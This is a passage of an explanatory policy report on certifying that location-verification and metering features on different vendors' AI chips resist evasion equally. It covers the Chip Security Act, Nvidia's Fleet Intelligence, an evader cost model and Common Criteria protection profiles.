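# Certifying that governance features on different vendors' AI chips are equally hard to defeat

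## AI chip governance features and what certification adds

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train or run AI models. The most common kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). A vendor is the company that designs and sells a chip, as distinct from the factory that makes it. Nvidia is the dominant vendor, and AMD, Intel and Google also design accelerators.

The United States restricts exports of the most capable AI chips to China and some other countries. An export officer can check a shipment at the border, but may never see the chips again during the years they are in use. A governance feature is any function on or around a chip that lets an outside party check or limit where or how someone uses it. Such features would allow checks to continue after the sale.

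The most relevant governance features are location verification and metering. Location verification checks where a chip is, usually by timing its signed replies to trusted servers at known places, called landmark servers. A quick reply means that the chip must be fairly near. Metering records how much computation a chip has done, in a form that people other than its owner can trust, so that a regulator could compare a company's account of a training run with what the hardware did. If vendors build these features differently, a regulator has to know whether one vendor's version is as hard to defeat as another's.

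### Attestation, the root of trust and the owner as attacker

Both features depend on attestation, which lets a chip identify itself to a remote verifier. During manufacture, the chip receives or generates a secret signing key, and the vendor issues a certificate for the matching public key. When a verifier requests attestation, the chip takes a cryptographic fingerprint of its firmware (the low-level software that runs it), signs the fingerprint together with a fresh random number from the verifier, and returns the result. The verifier checks the signature against the vendor's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the one the vendor gives for approved firmware. Passing both checks is good evidence that a genuine chip is running that firmware. It does not show where the chip is or what it has been computing, unless another function measures those things and the chip signs the measurements.

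The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds the key and checks the firmware. No lower layer checks it, so the chip's other protections can be no stronger than the root of trust. Someone who extracts the key can use an ordinary computer to impersonate the chip. A landmark server might then be timing responses from a machine in Singapore while the chip is in another country, and a meter would show whatever total the key holder chose to sign.

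Most computer security protects a device's owner from other people, but a governance feature on an AI chip may have to withstand the owner. An evader, meaning whoever holds the chip and wants to defeat the feature, can open the package in private, work without a fixed deadline, and ruin several chips while learning how to attack the rest. An accelerator loses value as newer ones arrive, though, so an attack that takes five years may come too late to be worth much. The defender is still in a far worse position than a company guarding a server in its own building, and is closer to a bank whose payment cards are in customers' wallets or an electricity company whose meters are in customers' houses.

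### Presence, function and resistance

A vendor that announces a location check may be claiming that the feature is present on the chip, that it works, or that it resists attack, and people easily confuse these claims. A vendor is unlikely to be wrong about presence, meaning whether its chips answer signed pings, and any customer could expose a false claim within a day. To work, the check has to give the right answer for an honest owner's chip, including on congested networks and in places far from any landmark server. Showing that it does takes measurements, which the vendor may well have made, but an announcement does not contain them.

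Resistance is much harder to show. The evidence is that capable people tried to defeat the feature and failed, but a regulator can learn little from their failure without knowing how skilled they were, how long they worked, what equipment they had and how much they knew about the design. A vendor's word is therefore enough to establish that a feature is present, but not to establish the other two claims. Commercial pressure does not help much either, because the buyer of an accelerator gains nothing from a location check that is hard to defeat, whereas a bank will pay for payment cards that are hard to copy.

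In security engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a feature works against a stated attacker. The attacker has to be stated because a feature that stops a curious technician may not stop a well-funded laboratory. Evaluation is the testing and review that produces the evidence, and certification is the official statement of the result, usually by a body that did not design the product. A certificate is only as reliable as the evaluation behind it, and it covers only the version, configuration and attacker that the evaluators considered. Certification gives a regulator an assessment of each vendor's chip against the same criteria and on the same scale. As of early December 2026, no public scheme of this kind appears to exist for AI accelerators.

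### The Chip Security Act

The strongest push towards mandatory features comes from the US Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it that May, would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced Representative Bill Huizenga's House bill on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

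Huizenga then offered a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence package, and that people close to the talks described the changes to it as minimal. Congress had not yet released or passed that package. The provisions below come from Huizenga's amendment of 28 June (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), and the enacted wording may differ.

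Within a year of enactment the Secretary would have to require that every covered chip sent abroad carry, or be subject to, a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. Those destinations are countries under a US arms embargo and any others the Secretary names. The requirement attaches to the exported product, and the Secretary must seek public comment on guidance about who exactly has to comply. Nothing in the text directs the Secretary to apply the requirement to a factory that makes chips without designing them. The requirement covers data-centre products only, and it does not reach chips inside the United States. The drafters list these kinds of mechanism:

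- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end user's approved site;
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or by another entity the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for ("attestation" here means a statement by a company, with no cryptography implied);
- location verification by pings to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
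- any other mechanism or combination that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An evader would need quite different methods and resources to defeat an audit than to defeat a ping check. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that merely "periodic" inspections give an operator the chance to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this by coming at random or at very short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise and was reading the version the committee passed in March, but the June text still contains the word "periodic" and the objection does not depend on a point of law. Defeating a signed ping takes a technical attack on either the chip or the timing. The list gives the Secretary no common unit for comparing the two.

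The Secretary could also require mechanisms that "vary by geographical region and by party", considering security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. Some variation is sensible, because a chip bound for a well-run data centre in an allied country probably needs less monitoring than one bound for a shell company. But the amendment doesn't define "party", which could cover customers, exporters or vendors, and doesn't require the permitted variants to be equally hard to defeat. On a broad reading, one vendor could satisfy the rule with pings and another with a yearly stock count.

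Under a rule of construction, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to mandate a location verification mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip, though the rule does not plainly forbid the Secretary to do so. The same rule covers kill switches and geofencing (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area). Vendors will therefore probably add software and firmware to their existing chips. Two vendors could then write equally careful software and still provide unequal protection, because the software would rely on roots of trust of different quality.

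The provision closest to a measure of resistance would require the Secretary to assess possible enhancements to the mechanisms within two years of enactment, and every year for three years after that. The assessment must cover how susceptible each method is to tampering and include "an estimate of the expected costs to implement at-scale methods" of tampering with the chips or getting round the checks. Estimating the cost at scale is right, since a smuggler with ten thousand chips cares about the cost of defeating all of them. But the estimate is for methods, such as pings in general, and the Secretary need not produce one for each vendor's product. The text also doesn't specify who should attack the chips to test them. In the 2025 Senate bill, the same estimate was due within one year, and the Secretary had to impose any further mechanism judged appropriate. Under the June text, the Secretary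 "may" do so, up to two years after finishing the assessment.

The June amendment contains no test standard, no accreditation of testers and no duty to certify a mechanism. It uses the word "certifies" only once, for the US-headquartered company in the second bullet above, which must certify that it keeps secure control of the chips, their repair and their disposal. Even the requirement to have a mechanism applies only so far as it is consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department is to send Congress 210 days after enactment. The amendment does address tampering by owners. The final rule may require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed where it should, including when there are signs that somebody has spoofed or disabled it. BIS would get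 no report of an attack that fools the mechanism completely, because the reading would be normal.

The legislation barely addresses metering. The 2025 Senate bill came closest of any version by calling for a study of "workload verification methods", but the June amendment dropped that phrase. A general clause on other methods of preventing unauthorised use would still let the Secretary study meters.

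### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the other vendors

On 30 November 2026, without waiting for Congress to finish negotiating, Nvidia, the largest vendor, announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The announcement came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Eastland recalled that an industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. According to the announcement, the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that products are where they should be.

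Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance service and still mostly does maintenance. In a May 2026 technical post, Nvidia described a small software agent that runs on the customer's servers and sends readings on power, temperature, errors and configuration to a cloud service Nvidia operates. The agent is read-only, so it cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code for outsiders to audit.

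The integrity check, which runs daily or on demand, is the part that matters for governance. The GPU signs its measurements using certificates that lead back to Nvidia's root of trust, and the agent collects them. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, for which Fleet Intelligence offers only monitoring. Hopper readings are unsigned, so they are only as reliable as the server they come from, which belongs to the customer. This gap matters because the H200, the most advanced processor that the US government has licensed Nvidia to sell to China, is a Hopper chip.

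It is much less clear how the tool establishes location. The May post describes grouping servers by the site where the customer enrolled them, but it does not describe a location test. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system relies on server telemetry and communications latency, which would make it a timing check, but neither Nvidia document confirms this. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia had given no start date for the requirement and no method for checking location during an audit. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has also not disclosed what happens to a neocloud that refuses.

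Nvidia's statements are good evidence that the governance features are present, and the integrity check probably works on the newer chips. The statements are very little evidence of how hard the features are to defeat, because Nvidia designed the root of trust, issues the certificates, sets the reference values, runs the service that compares them and reports the result. The published agent code helps address the worry that the tool might collect more than customers expect, but it cannot show how much work it would take to extract a signing key from a Blackwell chip. Nvidia's customers have little reason to ask about this. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, said his firm would gladly install the tool if doing so helped customers get approval for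 GPUs, and a weak check that BIS accepts would serve that purpose as well as a strong one.

Fleet Intelligence supports only Nvidia hardware, so other vendors would have to build their own equivalents. They already have some of the parts. AMD and Intel sell server processors that can produce attestations, and Google fits its servers with Titan, a root-of-trust chip it designed. None of these by itself locates an accelerator or meters its work, and a check built on them would use different keys, firmware and verification services from Nvidia's. If AMD told BIS that its location check was as strong as Nvidia's, the agency would have only the two vendors' assurances, with no common test for checking them.

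## Why evaders turn to the weakest vendor

A common test matters because an evader can choose whose chips to buy. A smuggling ring that wants the computing power of several thousand accelerators will probably care less about the brand than about the whole bill, which includes the work of defeating any governance feature on the chips. An evader who buys n chips from one vendor pays, for each unit of compute:

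(P + v + F/n) / q

P is the price of a chip. F is the one-off cost of finding an attack that works on that vendor's chips, including engineers, equipment and ruined chips, and v is the cost of applying the attack to each chip. The chip's performance relative to a reference chip is q, so dividing a cost per chip by q gives a cost per unit of compute, where one unit is what the reference chip delivers.

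The following figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Vendor A sells a chip for $30,000, and an attack on it costs $20 million to find and $3,000 a chip to apply. Vendor B sells a chip with 80% of the performance for $25,000, and an attack on it costs $2 million to find and $300 a chip to apply. For an evader buying 10,000 chips, finding the attack on A's chip adds $2,000 a chip, bringing the total to $35,000 each. B's chips cost $25,500 each including the attack, or $31,875 for the same performance as one of A's. The evader buys from B and saves about 9%.

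Suppose A doubles both of its attack costs. Compute from A would then cost the evader $40,000 a unit, but the evader still pays $31,875 because B is still on sale. If B instead adopts defences as good as A's original ones, B's compute would cost $37,500 a unit and A would become the cheaper target at $35,000.

| Case | Chip price | Attack cost per chip (v + F/n) | Relative performance | Evader's cost per unit of compute |
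|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | $30,000 | $5,000 | 1 | $35,000 |
| Vendor B as sold | $25,000 | $500 | 0.8 | $31,875 |
| Vendor B, just matching A | $25,000 | $3,000 | 0.8 | $35,000 |
| Vendor B with A's defences | $25,000 | $5,000 | 0.8 | $37,500 |

B needs an attack cost of only $3,000 per chip to match A, because B's hardware is worse value. Without governance features, a unit of compute would cost $31,250 from B and $30,000 from A.

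### Three meanings of "equivalent"

A regulator who demands equivalent protection from every vendor could mean that the chips must get the same test score, cost the same to attack, or cost an evader the same per unit of compute. Two chips can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

A test score, such as the points that smartcard laboratories award for the effort an attack needs, may combine the work of finding an attack with the work of repeating it. Two chips could therefore get the same score even if one is much cheaper to defeat in large numbers. For example, one chip might cost $50 million to break the first time and nothing after that, while another needs no research but costs $5,000 in labour per unit. An evader with 10,000 chips would pay $5,000 a chip for either type. An evader with 100,000 would pay $500 a chip for the first type and still $5,000 for the second.

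Equal attack costs are easier to interpret, as long as the regulator states how many chips it assumes the evader has. In the example, this standard would require an attack cost of $5,000 a chip from both vendors, which is $2,000 more than B needs. B's honest customers might pay for protection that does little, since an evader facing it would go to A.

Equal cost per unit of compute is the standard that matches the evader's choice, but the attack cost it requires changes whenever chip prices do. If B cut its price to $22,500, it would need an attack cost of $5,500 per chip to meet the standard. Even with A's defences, B would be the cheaper target at $34,375 a unit. Regulators cannot reissue security certificates every time prices change, so they would probably do better to set a common minimum attack cost, stated separately for finding and applying an attack, and use the per-unit figure to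 check whether any vendor's chips have become a cheaper target. The June amendment's method-by-method cost estimate would not show this.

### What research on attackers supports

*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) distinguishes a "weakest-link" game, in which the lowest protection level sets everyone's, from a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker compromises only the least protected participant. A city's flood wall is a weakest-link case, because water that gets over one low section reaches the whole city. AI chips have features of both games. If vendor B's chips are easier to defeat, evaders leave vendor A's alone, as in the weakest-target game. But export control still fails at vendor B, as the flood wall fails at its low section.

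In the weakest-target game, participants at equilibrium nearly always spend more on protection than would be best for the group, since each tries to stay slightly above the lowest. Chip vendors should not be expected to do the same, because the participants in the model lose money when someone attacks them, whereas a vendor whose location check fails has still sold the chip. The law does not add much of a loss either. Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. *Weakest Target Security Games with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011) reports that even one participant with little to lose changes the incentives of all the others to invest in prevention, and every chip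 vendor may have little to lose.

These game models assume that attackers choose the weakest target, so they cannot show that real ones do. Payment card fraud provides some evidence. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) reports that when British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals went on cloning British cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud in sales made without the card present also rose, far above the banks' forecast. The same article describes spammers and phishers who gather at the most careless internet providers and move only when a provider cleans up or shuts down. This resembles an evader choosing among vendors, although switching internet providers is presumably much cheaper than switching a computing cluster to another make of chip.

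Böhme and Moore also modeled a defender who is unsure what each attack costs, facing an attacker who knows. It can make sense for this defender to protect less at first, see where attacks come, and fix those places. A bank can do this because fraud shows up as losses. A regulator has much less chance to, because a defeated location check raises no alarm. It therefore needs to find the weak vendor by testing.

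There is also evidence that the effort of finding an attack shapes attackers' behaviour. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) predicts that attackers who aim at large numbers of machines will avoid taking up a new attack while an old one still works, and will prefer flaws that are easy to use. Two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec supported this, and earlier work cited in the paper found attackers using only about 100 of some 50,000 known vulnerabilities. An evader with a working attack on B would have the same reason not to start on A. But the paper contrasts web attackers with criminals who attack chip-and-PIN cards, which requires physical access. Those criminals use a small set of methods and update it quickly. A chip evader also has physical access, so may start on A sooner than the web data suggest.

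A weak spot does not always lead to harm, however. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that most internet users go unharmed each year, which is hard to explain if attackers exploit every weakest link. It argues that an attack on a million people has to be profitable on average. Guessing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs more than it earns. Similarly, breaking one chip in a laboratory does not imply a low v in the cost model across 10,000 chips. A published break of one vendor's chip is therefore weak evidence that evaders will turn to that vendor, unless it comes with an estimate of what breaking the second chip and the ten-thousandth would cost.

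*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) provides the most direct support for a common minimum. It simulates 50 ransomware gangs and 5,000 organisations, using published data on ransoms and security budgets. Requiring every organisation to spend at least 2% of its resources on security gave better results than letting each choose its own strategy, even when all of them chose perfectly. Hastings and Sethumadhavan take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game that needs coordination. However, their minimum applies to spending, and two chip vendors could spend the same share of revenue on security yet produce features that differ greatly in how hard they are to defeat. The result therefore supports having a minimum but doesn't show how to measure it.

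### Lock-in, supply and detection

The evader is less free to switch vendors than the formula implies, because much AI software is written for Nvidia's chips and moving it to another vendor's takes engineering work. In the example, B stays cheaper only if that work costs the evader less than $25 million, or $2,500 for each of the 10,000 chips. Poorly adapted software would also lower B's performance. If B delivered 0.73 of A's performance on the evader's own programs instead of 0.8, it would lose its advantage. This lock-in gives the smaller vendors some protection that they did not have to build, though less against a state that already writes software for several makes of chip.

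The claim that strengthening A changes nothing also depends on B having enough chips to sell. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain concentrated in a few companies, including the manufacturer TSMC. If B could supply only 4,000 chips, the evader would have to buy the rest from A, and A's defences would matter again.

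Detection differs from the other costs because it takes chips away. If inspectors recovered a tenth of the smuggled chips from each vendor before anyone could use them, the cost per usable unit would rise by the same proportion for both, and B would still be cheaper. Detection can change the ranking only if its rate differs between vendors. If evaders lost about 9% of the chips they bought from B and none from A, the two would cost the same per usable unit.

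An evader may also attack whichever check is easiest to defeat, which may not be the one on the chip. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. If the allegations are true, the difficulty of that deception did not depend on which vendor made the chips in the missing servers. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check that can be evaded is still worth having if it makes evasion harder, and they recommend combining several, for example by sending inspectors when a timing check gives an odd result. A non-working replica cannot respond to a signed ping, so the combination would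 at least force the evader to carry out two deceptions.

### Attacks that carry over between vendors

The formula counts F separately for each vendor, but vendors may share parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that some proposals for governance hardware recommend open-source root-of-trust designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. A common design would make it much easier to certify several vendors at once, and more outsiders could look for mistakes in it. However, an evader who found a flaw in one vendor's version could also use it against other vendors with the same design.

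Suppose the $2 million attack on B also worked on A's chips at the same $300 each. The cost of A's compute would fall from $35,000 to $30,500 a unit, below B's, and the evader would switch to A, which had looked well protected. F can also shrink when attackers share methods. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers seldom develop their own tools and mostly take them from a shared pool, often by buying them. If someone sold a method for defeating B's chips to ten smuggling rings, each would pay only a fraction of the cost of finding it. A regulator who wants protection that survives such sharing should give more weight to v, which every ring pays on every chip.

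### Ungoverned chips as a ceiling

A common floor on attack cost cannot raise the evader's total cost above the price of compute with no governance feature. If ungoverned compute cost $33,000 a unit (an invented figure), an attack cost of $1,400 per chip on B would be enough to reach that level, and raising the attack cost on A above $3,000 would have no effect on the evader.

Such compute could come from several sources. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming processors and linked them together for AI training, in breach of the company's terms. The Chip Security Act would not cover those chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers a proposed secure enforcement mechanism for AI chips, lists two more sources, secret manufacture of chips without the mechanism and stockpiles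 of legal chips that predate it. China's own chips are another source, though Ansari finds that published assessments of them differ widely. One describes Chinese manufacturing as generations behind in key areas, while another describes domestic chips as close to recent Western designs.

The ceiling should rise as old chips wear out and fall behind, but this will take time. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering needs 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that insecure chips already in use may need replacing. Until then, a very demanding certificate on new chips could be expensive for vendors while doing very little to hinder evaders.

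### How strong the floor has to be

In an April 2026 paper, Ansari argues that protection does not need to be perfect, and that how good it needs to be depends on the attacker. Commercial firms trying to avoid fees or reporting rules will mostly look for flaws in firmware and software. Well-funded non-state groups can physically attack some chips with equipment they can buy. States have specialised laboratories and can take a chip apart completely. For the firms and the non-state groups, he says, defeating the feature must cost more than complying with the rule. Against a state, the feature should ensure that an attack leaves evidence that inspectors or a chip registry can later detect, much as nuclear safeguards do.

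The standard works best for commercial firms. A cloud company that has to file a metering report can compare the cost of filing with the cost of an attack, and even B's $500 a chip, or $5 million for 10,000 chips, may well exceed the cost of filing. The standard works badly for a buyer in an embargoed country. That buyer can comply only by going without the chips, so the cost of an attack has to be compared with the value of the compute or the price of ungoverned chips. The paper gives no figures for either, and it does not measure the cost of attacking any existing accelerator.

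*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) assumes the adversary is a secret, non-state project with $1 billion to spend that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. On the invented figures, $1 billion would buy about 33,300 of A's chips if they had no governance feature, and about 29,700 if the project also had to pay to defeat one. Even A's defences, the stronger of the two, would reduce the project's compute by only 11%. To halve it, the attack would have to cost about as much per chip as the chip itself.

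Petrie proposes to reach that level by raising v. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would stop some essential part of the chip unless it received a fresh licence, so the attacker would have to defeat most of them separately on every chip. He estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors allotted to each block leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. Thousands of copies of one design would also share any logical flaw in it, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on a chip.

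Ansari's claim about states depends on physical attacks being too laborious to repeat on thousands of chips, which is plausible where every chip holds its own key. He names the exception, a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run and bring v close to zero. His standard for non-state groups is also unsuitable for a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats well-resourced states as the main threat and warns that advances in distributed training could let many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each jointly carry out a large training run, so even modest evasion would matter.

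Evidence of tampering is also useful only if somebody can look for it. Nuclear inspectors enter a country with its government's agreement, as Ansari acknowledges, and a government that has smuggled in embargoed chips will not invite anyone to examine them. Baker and colleagues suggest that treaty verifiers could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, but an export agency has no such agreement with the country receiving smuggled chips. Where inspectors do have access, different vendors' chips would also have to preserve evidence of tampering equally well, which the cost model leaves out. If two chips cost the same to defeat but only one kept a trace of the attack, a state that expected inspections would prefer the chip that kept none.

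## Common Criteria and FIPS 140: one requirement for different designs

A common minimum is useful only if a regulator can word it to fit every vendor's design and someone other than the vendor can check each chip against it. Governments already do this for other security products under two systems. Common Criteria, an international standard, covers almost any IT product, from smartcards to operating systems, and its evaluators look for ways to break each product. FIPS 140, a US standard that Canada also uses, covers the parts of products that hold keys, encrypt and sign, and its testers work through a fixed list of requirements. Neither system gives the cost of an attack in dollars.

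### From protection profile to certificate

Under Common Criteria, a regulator who wanted comparable accelerators would start with a protection profile, a document that sets the security requirements for a class of products. The profile describes the kind of product, the threats it must withstand, and the assumptions about who will use it and where. It then lists functional requirements, which state what the product must do, and assurance requirements, which state what evidence the vendor must supply and how evaluators must check it.

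Most functional requirements come from a catalogue in the standard, where each has a code. For example, FPT_PHP.3 is resistance to physical attack. Authors can define their own requirements where the catalogue has nothing suitable. They would have to do this for location verification, because the catalogue has no component for proving where a device is.

Each vendor then writes a security target for its own product. In it, the vendor identifies the exact version, claims conformance to the profile and explains how the product meets each requirement. The vendor also defines the target of evaluation, which is the part of the product that the evaluators will examine. This could be a whole accelerator or one small block of it. The evaluators assume that the rest, called the operational environment, behaves as the security target describes. A vendor can also write a security target without a profile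 and choose the threats and requirements itself.

An accredited laboratory, usually paid by the vendor, evaluates the product. It checks that the security target is consistent, reads design documents, reviews how the vendor develops and delivers the product, and runs tests. It also searches for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them. A certification body, in many countries a government agency, reviews the laboratory's findings and issues the certificate with a public report.

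Suppose a profile required an accelerator to sign each location challenge with a key that never leaves the chip. One vendor might do this with a separate security processor on the circuit board and another with a block inside the GPU. The laboratories would need different tests to check the two designs against the same requirement.

### Assurance levels and vulnerability grades

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a predefined package of assurance requirements. There are seven levels, each requiring more evidence than the one below it. At EAL1, the evaluators work mainly from the user manuals and a description of the product's interfaces. From EAL4 up, they also read source code or, for a chip, the code that describes its circuits. At EAL7, the vendor must specify the design mathematically.

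| Level | Official description | Vulnerability grade in the package | Attacker the product must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
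| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

The assurance level shows how closely evaluators looked, but the vendor chooses what they look at unless a protection profile specifies it. The work grows quickly with the size of the target, so a vendor that wants a high level has good reason to submit something small. The few products certified at EAL7 have included data diodes, simple devices that let data through in only one direction. Nobody could certify an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors at that level. A vendor could, however, get just the block that makes signatures certified at EAL6. Evaluators would have closely examined whether the block keeps its key secret, but not whether the rest of the chip uses the block properly. A rival's EAL4 certificate for the whole location function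 might be better evidence that the feature is hard to defeat.

The vulnerability-analysis grades, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, are closer to what a regulator needs because each refers to an attacker. At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluators search public sources for known flaws and test whether the product has them. At AVA_VAN.2 they also analyse the design, and from AVA_VAN.3 they use the source code or circuit description. The search becomes more systematic at the top two grades. At every grade the evaluators carry out attacks, and the product fails if any attack works within the stated attacker's means. Laboratories express those means as a points score.

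Vendors can add a higher grade for vulnerability analysis to a lower assurance package. Smartcard makers commonly pair EAL4 or EAL5 with AVA_VAN.5, and a regulator could ask the same of accelerators. But a grade is a threshold, and attacks that need more than the stated means don't prevent certification, so two chips with AVA_VAN.5 may differ a good deal in how far they exceed it. The grade also depends on the assumed environment. If a chip earned AVA_VAN.5 on the assumption that it sits in a guarded room, a regulator could learn almost nothing from the certificate about how well the chip resists an evader who owns the room.

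### The nearest existing profile

There appears to be no protection profile for AI accelerators. The closest is the *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (version 2.1, November 2025), which covers the small security blocks inside phones and other devices. It comes from the Dedicated Security Components international technical community (iTC), a working group of vendors, laboratories and government certification bodies. The group lists only Google and Samsung as direct industry contributors, so the other large accelerator vendors seem to have had little part in it.

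A dedicated security component is hardware with its own firmware, isolated from the main operating system and built into a larger device. An accelerator's root of trust fits this description well. The profile defines seven services: the component takes in keys and credentials, binds them to rules about their use, stores them, uses them for authorised callers, attests its state to a remote party, destroys them when nobody needs them, and exports them only in protected form. It must also have an identity bound to the hardware, which outsiders should be able to trace to the manufacturer.

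The profile lists physical attacks among its threats, including probing, physical manipulation, fault injection (disturbing a chip so that it makes a mistake the attacker can use) and environmental stress. Products must resist physical attack and stay secure when someone induces a fault. So far, the profile could almost have been written for the root of trust in a governed accelerator.

The profile's assumptions make it unsuitable for AI chip governance. It assumes that the device's owner is not an attacker, and it requires the platform holder to ensure that no attacker has "prolonged, unsupervised physical access". If a device is lost or stolen, the holder is supposed to revoke its credentials promptly. These assumptions are reasonable for a phone, whose owner wants to keep thieves out. They fail when the evader is the owner, who will not report smuggled accelerators missing.

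The assurance requirements are also light, matching the EAL1 package with vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN.1. So although a certified component must meet a requirement for physical resistance, evaluators only have to test it against an attacker with basic means.

The profile does offer consistency between laboratories. Dedicated Security Component iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2024), written for version 2.0, gives evaluators specific activities for each requirement, to make their work more objective and repeatable. If they cannot complete one successfully, the product normally fails, and any exception needs the certification body's agreement. When searching for vulnerabilities, evaluators draw hypotheses from public reports, the technical community, their own team and automated tools, so two laboratories testing different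 vendors' chips would at least start from the same list of sources.

### What a location or metering profile would add

The largest change would be to treat the owner as an attacker. A governance profile would drop the assumption that attackers have limited access, and it would have to move the power to revoke a chip's credentials from the holder to the regulator or the vendor. AVA_VAN.5 would be the natural grade for protecting the signing keys.

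A governance profile also needs to address who controls the component. Version 2.1 describes separate administrator roles for the manufacturer and the owner, but treats them as one role unless a requirement distinguishes them. In a governed accelerator, a combined role would give an owner trying to evade the controls the manufacturer's privileges. Version 2.1 already allows for devices that hold data their user does not own, and it lists unauthorised access to that data as a threat. A governance profile could extend this by making a regulator the owner of the location key or the meter's total.

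For location verification, the authors would also have to:

- make attestation mandatory, since version 2.1 only permits it, and require a different key in every chip;
- set a limit on how long the chip may take to answer a challenge, because variation in that time blurs the distance estimate;
- require a bond between the component that answers and the processor that does the computing, since a reply is evidence only of where the answering component is;
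- decide whether the landmark servers belong to the evaluated product or to its environment.

If the servers are part of the environment, evaluators assume that they work, so the certificate does not cover them and somebody else has to check them. The existing profile generally leaves remote connections to software on the host device, which here belongs to the evader. That is tolerable if the host can delay or block a signed reply but cannot forge one, and the profile would have to make resistance to forgery a tested requirement.

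The profile would need more new material for metering. It would have to define the quantity to be counted, require that no computation can bypass the counter, and specify what the meter does when it loses power or contact with the regulator. Version 2.1 provides for a factory reset, which a meter's total would have to survive. It requires protection against reloading an old state only for components with certain features, and this protection would become mandatory for all components.

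The tests may be the hardest part. A profile can require in one sentence that a counter resist tampering, but laboratories would need an agreed way to judge whether two different counters do so equally well. NIST's *Hardware Security*, which describes a programme at the US standards agency, acknowledges a similar gap for techniques that protect chip designs, some of which lack measurements of how well they work. The agency plans to develop such measurements, along with a public collection of faulty and corrected chip designs for testing tools. NIST has also published proof-of-concept designs for keeping cloud workloads in a trusted location, but it offers them as guidance for cloud customers who want to know where their work runs, and does not certify products.

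### How two equal certificates can hide unequal protection

Suppose vendors A and B each announce a location-capable accelerator certified at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5. A's target of evaluation includes the key store, the signing circuit, the firmware that answers challenges and the mechanism that updates that firmware. B's includes only the key store and signing circuit, and its security target contains the assumption that the firmware feeding them is genuine. Both laboratories do honest and competent work, and both certificates are correct.

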